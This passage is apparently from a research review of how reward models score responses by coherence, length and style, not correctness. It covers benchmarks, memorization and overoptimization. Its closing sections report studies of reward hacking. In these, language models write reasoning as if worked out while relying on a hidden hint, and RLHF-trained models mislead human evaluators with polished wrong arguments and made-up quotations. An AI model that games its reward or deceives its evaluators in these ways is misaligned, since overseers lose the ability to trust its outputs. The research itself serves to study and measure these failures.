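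Changing one detail of the caption, such as turning a red fence into a blue one, gave better results. Length and style then stay almost the same, so the reward model has to use the image. Another reward model, trained on pairs of human-written and machine-written captions for the same images, scored 36% on the benchmark, which is below chance. When used for best-of-N, it picked captions with more invented objects. Human authorship had predicted the label well in training, but it was no help in choosing between two machine-written captions.

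A result in the same paper explains these failures. In an idealized case, and apart from a scaling factor, the best-fitting score is

score = log(frequency among chosen responses / frequency among rejected responses) + constant,

with both frequencies taken for the given prompt. Every property that is more common among the chosen responses raises the score, whether or not the developers meant to reward it.

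Different networks can learn opposite shortcuts from the same data. Li and colleagues used the same recipe to train a 2-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on edited captions, two thirds of which were the same length as the originals. In a benchmark category where length reveals the answer, the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%, because the scores they assigned were correlated with length in opposite directions. The training data had done little to determine how the models weighted length.

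These experiments used small scoring layers on top of frozen networks, and such layers can only reweight features the network already computes. Full fine-tuning can create new features, so it might learn to check facts where a scoring layer cannot, but it might also learn new shortcuts.

### What reward models memorize

A large network has another way to fit its labels, which is to memorize individual pairs.

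*What do Reward Models Memorize?* measured this for each pair as

memorization = average p when the pair is in the training data − average p when it is not,

where p is again the model's probability for the annotator's choice. The researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets of the data, with each pair present in 20 and absent from 5. They did this for PRISM and for the English part of Community Alignment. They then tested which of 84 properties of the responses, together with information about the users, predicted the results.

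Memorization was strongest for pairs in which users had a strong preference. Ideally, a reward model would learn general rules for such obvious pairs and memorize only the exceptions. The models gave these labels a high probability after training on them, but did not recognize similar cases among unseen pairs. Since the Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, a model can keep lowering it by widening the score gaps on pairs it already ranks correctly. For PRISM, part of the effect may come from the training formula, which included the strength of each preference, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the formula did not include it.

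The reward models also learned how researchers had collected the datasets. In PRISM, which chat model wrote a response was among the best predictors of what a reward model would get right. The reward models gave high scores to responses in the style of a generally popular chat model, and had to memorize the cases in which a less popular one had won. This shortcut could easily hide a problem with correctness. A better chat model is usually more accurate, so rewarding its style usually favors accurate responses, but it also rewards the model's mistakes.

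In Community Alignment, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Most of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers think the models memorized traits of that group.

The reward models relied on length and compliance more for unseen pairs than for pairs they had trained on. The exceptions they had to memorize in training included pairs in which annotators had preferred a short answer or a refusal. Good results on training pairs that break a shortcut, such as favoring longer answers, therefore don't show that the model has stopped using it.

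The study trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The extra passes exaggerate memorization compared with ordinary practice. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but commercial reward models may be much larger. The findings are also limited because they are associations and neither dataset records which responses were correct.

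### Reward models without preference labels

If coherence predicts so many labels, a reward model that has learned only coherence should do fairly well on preference tests. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained something close to such a model in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut mathematical web pages into passages and split each passage into a 512-token opening and a 1,024-token continuation. For each opening, the true continuation counted as the chosen response, and the continuations of the other passages in the same batch counted as rejected. With 32 passages in a batch, each opening gave 31 comparisons. The researchers trained on these with the Bradley-Terry loss, without having a person or AI judge compare any responses.

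The rejected continuations come from similar pages, so they share much of the true continuation's vocabulary and format. The true continuation differs because it follows from the opening. Fan and colleagues describe the signal as coherence between the opening and the continuation. Coherence here means fitting the prompt, not just surface coherence.

Training on 11 million tokens raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points overall and 16.1 points in mathematics. It also improved results on safety questions, which the training text did not cover. The final score was still low, at 36.2%, where guessing gives about 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model of the same size trained on curated preference data, scored 74.7%. The same method reached 57.0% when it started from a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions.

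The choice of comparisons mattered here too. When the researchers split passages only between sentences, the gain in mathematics fell from 16.1 points to 4.6. They explain that this rule discarded many passages, so the ones left in a batch came from unrelated pages and the wrong continuations were easy to reject. But splitting mid-sentence also adds a grammatical clue to the true continuation, so the two versions differed in more than difficulty.

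The improvement in mathematics may mean that the model learned something about correctness, because the next line of a calculation has to follow from the previous one. Or the model may have learned to recognize text that belongs together, which happens to help on the benchmark. The training signal doesn't distinguish between these explanations. For example, one of the pages asks for the height of a room that measures 24 by 48 feet and is 56 feet from one corner to the opposite one, and gives the correct answer, 16 feet. If the page had given 18 feet, with working to match, training would have rewarded that continuation too.

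Fan and colleagues also used their 7-billion-parameter reward model to train language models. A small Llama model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, close to the 43.9% it reached with the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model. But accuracy rose to 39.9% with the same reward model before it was trained on any web text, so the web text accounted for only about 2 points of the 15-point gain.

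The method may be more useful as preparation for ordinary preference training. The researchers further trained their 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Its RewardBench 2 score rose by 10.4 points, compared with 6.5 for a model that had not been trained on the web text. A model that had already been trained to follow instructions gained 13.1 points.

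*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that score each step of a solution. Its reward model learned without step labels or checks of the final answers. It was competitive with models trained on expert labels, both for selecting solutions and as a reward in reinforcement learning, but it may be worse than the best supervised models at locating the step where a solution goes wrong.

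## Testing whether the reward model tracks correctness

A reward model can match most unseen labels and still rank nearly every conflict pair wrongly, because those pairs make up a small part of the data. To learn what determines the scores, researchers have to control the input. Some delete or change part of it and measure how much the score changes. Others build pairs of responses that differ in one known way and record which scores higher.

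### Removing or changing the question

A reward model that judges correctness should need the question to score a solution. Xu and colleagues tested this in February 2025 on four reward models for mathematics. Two were Skywork process reward models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, built on Qwen 2.5. The other two, an outcome reward model and a process reward model, were built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All four were trained on correctness labels, so annotators' tastes cannot explain any tendency to score solutions highly just because they read well.

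The problems came from five datasets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (competition problems), OlympiadBench (olympiad problems), GaoKao-2023-En (questions from China's university entrance exam, in English) and Minerva Math (university-level science and mathematics). Language models wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem. The researchers then altered the reward model's input in six ways.

| Alteration | What the reward model sees |
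|---|---|
| Question removed | The solution alone |
| First half of the steps removed | The question and the end of the solution |
| Last half of the steps removed | The question and the start of the solution |
| All steps removed | The question and the final answer |
| Questions shuffled | The solution under a different problem's question |
| Numbers changed | The solution under its own question, with random numbers in it |

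Removing the question generally changed the smaller Skywork model's scores the least, measured by the absolute difference between the original score and the score after each alteration. Removing the last half of the steps often changed scores more than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them more than any other deletion. Shuffling the questions had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one, especially on GSM8K.

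Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem. They kept this conclusion when the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

The score changes alone don't support this conclusion. Changing the numbers in a question makes a correct solution wrong, so a good reward model should lower its score sharply, and developers would want to see the large effect that new numbers have. When the question is missing, no score is clearly right, and a reasonable model would score the solution using whatever text remained. The absolute difference also doesn't show whether a score rose or fell, and a solution that already scored near zero could not fall much further.

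In a second analysis, the researchers examined rankings, which matter more than raw scores for selecting responses. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions to each problem in MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The researchers ranked the solutions with the smaller Skywork model and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings before and after each alteration, where 1 means the order stayed the same. Removing the question changed the order least, regardless of the number of solutions. Removing the first half of the steps changed it much more, and shuffling the questions also had a noticeable effect.

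Rankings can also mislead. A single solution from this Qwen model was correct 83.2% of the time on MATH500, so much of each ranking only ordered correct solutions relative to one another. A reward model could reorder those solutions harmlessly, or keep their order and move the one wrong solution to the top.

### What best-of-N loses without the question

Best-of-N gives a more direct measure, because the answer key shows whether the selected solution is right. The table gives average accuracy on four of the datasets, excluding GaoKao. For the larger Skywork model, two of the published averages don't match the per-dataset results, so the table uses recalculated values (65.5 and 64.5).

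| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 | Llama outcome, N = 8 | Llama process, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Unaltered | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
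| Questions shuffled | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues emphasize that removing the question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for the smaller Skywork model. But selection had raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. Differences this small are also unreliable. On MATH500 with N = 8, the same reward model selected a correct solution more often without the last half of the steps (87.0%) than with all of them (84.6%).

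The Llama results are more informative, because a 1-billion-parameter language model wrote the solutions and most of them were wrong. The outcome reward model raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%. Without the question, accuracy reached only 32.2%, a loss of about 3 of the 10 points gained. Removing the first half of the steps lowered accuracy just as much, and removing the last half lowered it slightly less, so for this reward model, at least, the question mattered as much as half of the solution.

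Shuffling the questions reduced accuracy to 24.0%, no better than picking a solution at random. A reward model that ignored the question would have kept the same accuracy. The Llama process model and the larger Skywork model also lost all of their gain over random selection. The smaller Skywork model had gained much less, and it kept about half of that. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether all the solutions to a problem were paired with the same wrong question. If they weren't, differences between the questions may have disrupted the ranking.

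The tables therefore contradict the strongest reading of the paper, that reward models do not use the question. They also show that without the question, the Llama outcome model keeps 71% of its gain and the Llama process model keeps 77%.

### Solutions that restate their question

That much of the gain could survive for an innocent reason, which is that mathematical solutions usually repeat the question. Suppose a shop sells 3 boxes of 12 pencils every day, and the question is how many pencils it sells in 5 days. Here are three solutions:

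- The shop sells 3 × 12 = 36 pencils a day, so in 5 days it sells 36 × 5 = 180.
- The shop sells 3 × 12 = 36 pencils a day, so in 5 days it sells 36 × 5 = 170.
- The shop sells 3 × 12 = 36 pencils a day, so in 7 days it sells 36 × 7 = 252.

The second solution contains a multiplication error that a reader can spot without seeing the question. The third solution's arithmetic is correct, but it uses the wrong number of days, which a reader can notice only by checking the question. If the question were removed, a reward model that carefully checks every line would still catch errors like the one in the second solution and would miss only misreadings like the one in the third.

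On this account, the 3 points that the Llama outcome model lost may reflect only how often the small language model misread a problem. Movva and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why prompts added so little to their predictions of annotators' labels.

Xu and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish this account from their own. They removed the question and the opening steps in separate tests, so the facts of the problem were still somewhere in the reward model's input each time. If solutions restate the question mostly at the start, the loss from removing both should be far larger than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Researchers could also delete the question and replace its numbers wherever the solution repeats them.

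Consistency and correctness are also hard to separate in mathematics because many errors are inconsistencies, where a wrong line doesn't follow from the one before. A model that checks whether the lines agree will therefore catch many of them. To show that a reward model prefers coherence to correctness, researchers need pairs that set a coherent wrong solution against a less coherent correct one, and none of these alterations produces such a pair.

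### Pairs that separate facts from style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models track correctness using matched pairs of responses. Earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair on chat, mathematics and code. For chat, the researchers had it insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked that the originals were accurate and the altered versions contained errors. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and used answer keys and unit tests to pick one right and one wrong. A fourth group of prompts tests safety, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the wrong responses to the harmful requests in that group.

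GPT-4o then rewrote each response in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting. Three versions of the correct response and three of the wrong one give nine comparisons per prompt, which the benchmark sorts into three levels:

- Easy: the correct response is the longer or more heavily formatted one.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
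- Hard: the wrong response is the longer or more heavily formatted one.

In one of the paper's examples, a factual error barely changed the reward model's score. The model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect sentence raised its score to 4.66.

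Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best overall, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 89.0% on Easy pairs, 74.7% on Normal pairs and 46.6% on Hard pairs, where guessing would score 50%. On Hard pairs in mathematics and code, it scored only 28.4% and 30.7%, which means it preferred the wrong response more than two-thirds of the time. The 46.6% average obscures much of this failure because it weights four subjects equally, and the model must have averaged about 64% on Hard pairs in the other two, chat and safety.

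Liu and colleagues also used the benchmark to test the correctness score from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which was trained on HelpSteer2 ratings and predicts correctness and verbosity separately. They plotted the two scores for each response. The correctness score clearly separated right from wrong responses only in safety. In mathematics and code the two groups largely overlapped, so the score was a poor measure of whether a solution worked. This may be partly because HelpSteer2's annotators skipped non-trivial code.

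Hard pairs resemble conflict pairs, but the correct response in a Hard pair is shorter or plainer, and a short, plain answer can be fully coherent. The short chat answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 to 490, so a reward model may be comparing a correct answer that leaves a lot out with a thorough one that contains an error. It should still give the correct answer the higher score, but if it doesn't, it may be rewarding completeness as well as polish.

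### How much scores have improved

Later models do much better on Hard pairs. The table combines results from Liu and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026). *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes reward models trained on a much larger and more carefully selected set of preference pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
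| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B on the older Skywork data (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

Between the first Skywork model and the 8-billion-parameter model of 2025, accuracy rose by 23.5 points on Hard pairs but only 2.9 points on Easy ones. A test of only Easy pairs would have shown little of this progress.

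Newer reward models don't always show this improvement. For *Patterning in Practice*, researchers trained a reward model in 2026 on the older Skywork preference data, and it scored 42.4% on Hard pairs. The 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the newer data scored 54.8%, although it is about fifteen times smaller. The two started from different language models, so the data may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers adjusted the training to reduce the bias, the 2026 model's Hard score rose to 52.6% and its Easy score fell from 87.6% to 82.0%.

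A reward model can also be biased toward short, plain answers. SOLAR seems to be, since it did better when the wrong response had the more elaborate style. A high Hard score therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores style. Developers also have to check that its Easy score is close to its Hard score.

General-purpose language models now do even better as AI judges. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports overall RM-Bench scores of 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 91.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It doesn't break these scores down by difficulty, but if the three levels count equally, Gemini must have scored at least 81% on Hard pairs, even if it got every other pair right.

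The same study gives a possible reason. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the responses, and another to assess the responses against many criteria. After reinforcement learning, both scored 71.0% on benchmark questions about preference. On questions about correctness, the one that solved the problem first scored 77.7% and the other 71.5%.

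### Choosing one correct answer from four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of errors but doesn't control style in the same way. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six areas, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one acceptable response among four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one right answer over another.

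Factual questions are the hardest to label. The researchers had two language models judge each response independently, kept only the responses on which both agreed, and checked a sample by hand. A false response could therefore be labeled correct if both models misjudged it. For mathematics, the researchers started with the majority answer among the responses, then verified every problem themselves.

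| Model | Factuality | Mathematics | Focus | Average of all six areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 75.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 82.7 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B, v0.2 | 76.7 | 67.2 | 91.7 | 75.3 |

The Focus questions bear on the dispute over whether reward models need the prompt. To make the wrong responses, the researchers changed the user's prompt slightly and had a language model answer the changed version. These responses may be fluent but don't quite fit the original prompt. The best reward model's score of 98.4% suggests that it detects even slight mismatches. But some of the wrong responses may also be worse in ways that are visible without the prompt, and nobody has reported the model's score on these questions with the prompt removed.

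The factuality scores are harder to explain. An 8-billion-parameter model almost certainly stores fewer facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it scored 9 points higher. Part of the reason may be that language models wrote some of the wrong responses under instructions to make subtle errors. Those instructions could leave traces in the writing that a trained reward model can detect even when it lacks the relevant facts. The reward model may also be better at scoring because it was trained for this task.

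A reward model's ability to check correctness also depends on the language model it started from. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same data, starting from different language models. Those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher in mathematics than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, which fits the idea that a reward model needs some ability to solve a problem to recognize a wrong solution.

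Across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on other tasks when each reward model selected the best of 16 responses. It predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Even for best-of-N selection, a reward model with a good average can still be biased toward style. The last model in the table scored 76.7% on factual questions with four choices, but only 42.1% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, which have two choices.

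Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a more recent RewardBench 2 score of 92.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 84.1%. They measure accuracy on pairs, and beating one wrong response is easier than beating three. If a judge won each comparison 92.1% of the time independently, it would win all three only 78% of the time.

### Adding jargon, lists and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of style one at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a response to each question to contain more of the feature, then rewrite the result without it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both responses would carry whatever traces the rewriting leaves.

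Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three AI judges. They report how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, which they call skew, and how often it disagrees with the human majority, which they call miscalibration.

The reward models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. The preference for lists is stronger but less worrying, because people liked the lists too, and models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, so there the models matched people's choices no more often than random guessing would have. The AI judges chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

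Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in the training labels. All four reward models had been trained on the older Skywork data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one response had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight imbalance that could produce a strong preference only if the model had few other signals to learn from or if jargon came with other qualities annotators liked. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models tended to choose responses with the five features (average correlation +0.36), while people mildly disliked them (−0.12).

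That link is only a correlation, but the attempted fix adds some evidence that training data controls these preferences. The researchers took pairs in which neither response had the feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and trained on the new pairs and some ordinary ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

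The fix increased disagreement for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the new training overcorrected, because the models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less. Overcorrection is likely with these pairs because the added feature always appears in the rejected response. This teaches a model to penalize lists, whereas adding lists to the chosen response in half of the pairs would teach it to ignore them.

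This study uses human preference as its standard throughout, so it doesn't show that any model scored a false response above a true one. A sentence full of jargon can be true, but vagueness is related to correctness because a vague claim is harder to prove wrong. A reward model that scores vague responses higher lets language models avoid checkable statements.

### Right answers with unreliable reasoning

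A response can also be misleading even when its final answer is right. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that get the answer from a hint and then write out reasoning as if they had worked it out. They produced these models by training them on problems with the answer hidden in the prompt. In mathematics, for example, each question's number was also its answer. They count a correct response as shortcut reasoning if the model fails on the same problem without the hint.

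They then gave two Skywork-Reward-V2 models equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, half of each with faithful reasoning and half with shortcut reasoning. They set the acceptance threshold to make as many accepted responses correct as possible. Among accepted responses, the share that were correct was higher than the share with faithful reasoning, by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in code.

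Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models favor coherent, plausible reasoning and are easily misled by shortcuts. They suggest that shortcut reasoning often reads more fluently, but they didn't measure fluency.

The gap is weaker evidence of a preference for shortcuts than it appears. Half of the correct responses involve shortcuts, so a reward model that accepted every correct response and rejected every incorrect one would have a gap of 50 points without favoring shortcuts. If a model did favor them, fewer than 50% of the responses it accepted would be faithful. The gap does show that the models separated right from wrong answers better than faithful from shortcut reasoning.

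It isn't clear that the reward models could have detected the shortcuts, because a response may contain no sign that its writer used a hint. GPT-4o also did poorly when the researchers asked it to spot shortcuts from the written reasoning. The validity of the written steps would matter more for correctness, but the study didn't check it. When the researchers appended a sentence warning that a response probably didn't reflect the model's real decision process, the reward models accepted more faithful responses. That fix works only if something other than the reward model detects the shortcut.

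### Preferences that survive paraphrase

Not every test has found that reward models depend on wording. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs in which one response meets a particular user's stated needs and the other ignores them. To rule out clues in the wording, they had a language model paraphrase every response, changing its vocabulary and sentence structure. They compared the accuracy of six reward models on the original and paraphrased pairs.

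Rephrasing changed accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, and two of the six models improved slightly. If the models had chosen mainly by phrasing, their accuracy should have moved toward 50%. The researchers conclude that the preferences depend on meaning.

This is evidence against the idea that reward models respond only to surface form, but it has limits. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of a model's choices change, as happened in Wu's label-swapping experiment. The six models' accuracy on the original responses also differs by up to 6.5 points between two of the paper's tables, three times the largest effect of paraphrasing.

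Paraphrasing may also preserve some features of style, such as length and the order of points. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on style alone, using either the frequency of common words like "the" and "of" or measures such as sentence length and punctuation. These classifiers picked the preferred response 61% to 65% of the time, while the six reward models scored 60% to 68% in the paraphrase test. The classifiers had the advantage of training on this benchmark's own pairs, but their results show that the two kinds of response differ in style.

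The largest limitation is that the benchmark measures whether a response suits a person's needs. Human reviewers rated nearly all the responses as factually sound, with averages above 4.5 out of 5 for both kinds, so a reward model could recognize the more suitable response without being able to tell a true statement from a false one. Researchers could easily adapt the method to test correctness by paraphrasing RM-Bench's correct and incorrect responses and counting how many choices change.

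### A test that reports conflict pairs separately

Developers can combine the best parts of these studies into one test, which needs questions with known answers from the subjects where they will use the reward model. A convenient source is PPE Correctness, which *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes as 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, labeled by automatic checks. Its prompts come from existing tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. Developers interested in truth should leave out the instruction-following prompts, because a response can follow a formatting instruction and still be false.

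For each question, developers take one correct and one incorrect response and write a polished and a clumsy version of each, like the four answers about Rome and New York. As in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the same model should rewrite all four versions, so that no version stands out. The developers then have to check the facts again, since rewriting can repair an error or introduce one. People who don't know which answers are right should confirm that the polished versions are easier to follow.

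Developers can test whether the reward model uses the question by taking two versions of a problem, such as the pencil problem with 5 days and with 7 days, and a correct solution to each. The reward model scores both solutions under both questions. A model that ignores the question will score the same solution higher each time and so be right only once, which means that a model that is right both times must be comparing the solutions with the question. Deleting the question is a poor test, for the reasons that complicate Xu and colleagues' results.

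The table shows what two extreme reward models would score.

| Comparison | Judges only correctness | Judges only surface coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polished, against wrong and clumsy | 100% | 100% |
| Correct against wrong, equally polished | 100% | 50% |
| Correct and clumsy, against wrong and polished (conflict pairs) | 100% | 0% |
| Crossed questions, right both times | 100% | 0% |

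Developers should report each row separately for each subject, because good results on safety or on easy pairs can hide failures elsewhere. An overall average would depend mostly on how many pairs of each kind they wrote. Four hundred conflict pairs per subject give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

A single figure for conflict pairs still depends on how clumsily the correct responses are written. Developers can make several versions of each correct response, from one with a few awkward sentences to one that is barely readable, and find the point at which the reward model begins to prefer the wrong answer. They can then decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. The figure also depends on how wrong the incorrect answers are, so the set should include both slightly wrong and completely wrong ones.

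Written pairs don't measure how often such conflicts arise in use. To find out, developers can have the reward model choose among the 32 unedited responses to each PPE prompt, or among responses from their own language model. Whenever it picks a wrong response over a correct one, they can show both to readers who don't know the answer and ask which is more coherent. If the readers usually choose the wrong response, coherence is a likely cause of the reward model's mistakes. If they split evenly, the reward model probably can't solve the problems.

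## What a language model learns when trained on the reward

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favor responses that the reward model scores highly, whether they are good or overrated. Optimizing strongly can therefore make overrated responses common, even if they were rare before optimization.

### How optimization magnifies a small error

The earlier worked example scored a response as 0.69 × correct + 1.20 × coherent. Here we use the same score but let coherence run from 0 to 2, so that a response can be unusually polished. Suppose a language model answers a question in three ways.

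| Response | Coherence | Share of responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1 | 60% | 1.89 |
| Wrong and muddled | 0 | 38% | 0 |
| Wrong and unusually polished | 2 | 2% | 2.40 |

This reward model would look excellent in ordinary tests. If developers paired correct and wrong responses at random, it would rank 95% of the pairs correctly, because only one wrong response in 20 is polished. The correlation between score and correctness is 0.93.

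Best-of-N picks a polished wrong response whenever the N samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. It picks a correct response with probability 0.98^N − 0.38^N.

| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected response is correct | 60% | 90% | 72% | 27% |
| Average score of selected response | 1.18 | 1.89 | 2.03 | 2.26 |

Selection helps at first because it discards the muddled answers. With more samples, the choice is nearly always between clear correct answers and polished wrong ones, and the reward model scores the wrong answer higher in every such pair. The correlation of 0.93 depended on the muddled answers, so it disappears once they are gone. Developers can't detect this from the average score, which keeps rising. In Wu's experiment, top scores rose with N even when the reward model had been trained on pure noise.

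Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, training ideally gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, the trained model is right 87% of the time with λ = 1 and only 15% of the time with λ = 0.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) applies the same formula to a similar case, in which the reward correlates with quality until training concentrates on a rare bad response.

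The size of a reward model's error matters less than which responses it affects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm. Error causes problems when it is largest among the highest-scoring responses.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes mathematical results that treat the score as true quality plus an error. If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme quality, the correlation between score and quality falls toward zero under strong selection, and further optimization achieves nothing. If they are even more common, the correlation turns negative and optimization makes things worse. An answer can't be more than fully correct, but it can nearly always be longer or more confident, so a reward model that gives credit for length or confidence is at particular risk.

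A decline isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score* lists several possible patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. Suppose one in 60 of the correct responses in the example were also unusually polished. These would get the highest score, 3.09. Accuracy would still fall, to 62% at N = 64, but it would recover to 92% at N = 256 because larger samples are more likely to include one of these responses.

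*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which raising the reward lowers true quality. It describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. The rise was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures this distance by comparing the output probabilities of the original and trained models. But a high gold score did not guarantee a correct answer. To find out whether optimization misleads people about correctness, researchers need tasks with known answers and human judges.

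### Wrong answers that convinced more people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on imperfect rewards. Before and after training, they measured how often the outputs were correct and how often people thought they were correct.

The first task was reading comprehension on the QuALITY dataset, in which each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two answer options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose an option and argue for it. The researchers trained this model separately with a task-specific reward model, which had learned from human verdicts on such arguments, and a general one, which had learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

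The second task was programming, using problems from the APPS benchmark that have 34 unit tests on average. The researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study found that people usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

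For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage, but could read only about a fifth of it in that time at 250 words a minute. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

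Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

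After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase in evaluators' errors. There were only about 100 such questions per setup, but in all three setups most evaluators made more errors after training. They had not become careless, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

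Before training, the model sometimes began an argument in the reading task by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their logical errors subtler. It also invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it argued that open-access publishing would increase publishers' funds and supported the claim with made-up quotations about gains to the British and Australian economies. The statistics in them did not measure publishers' income, but an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

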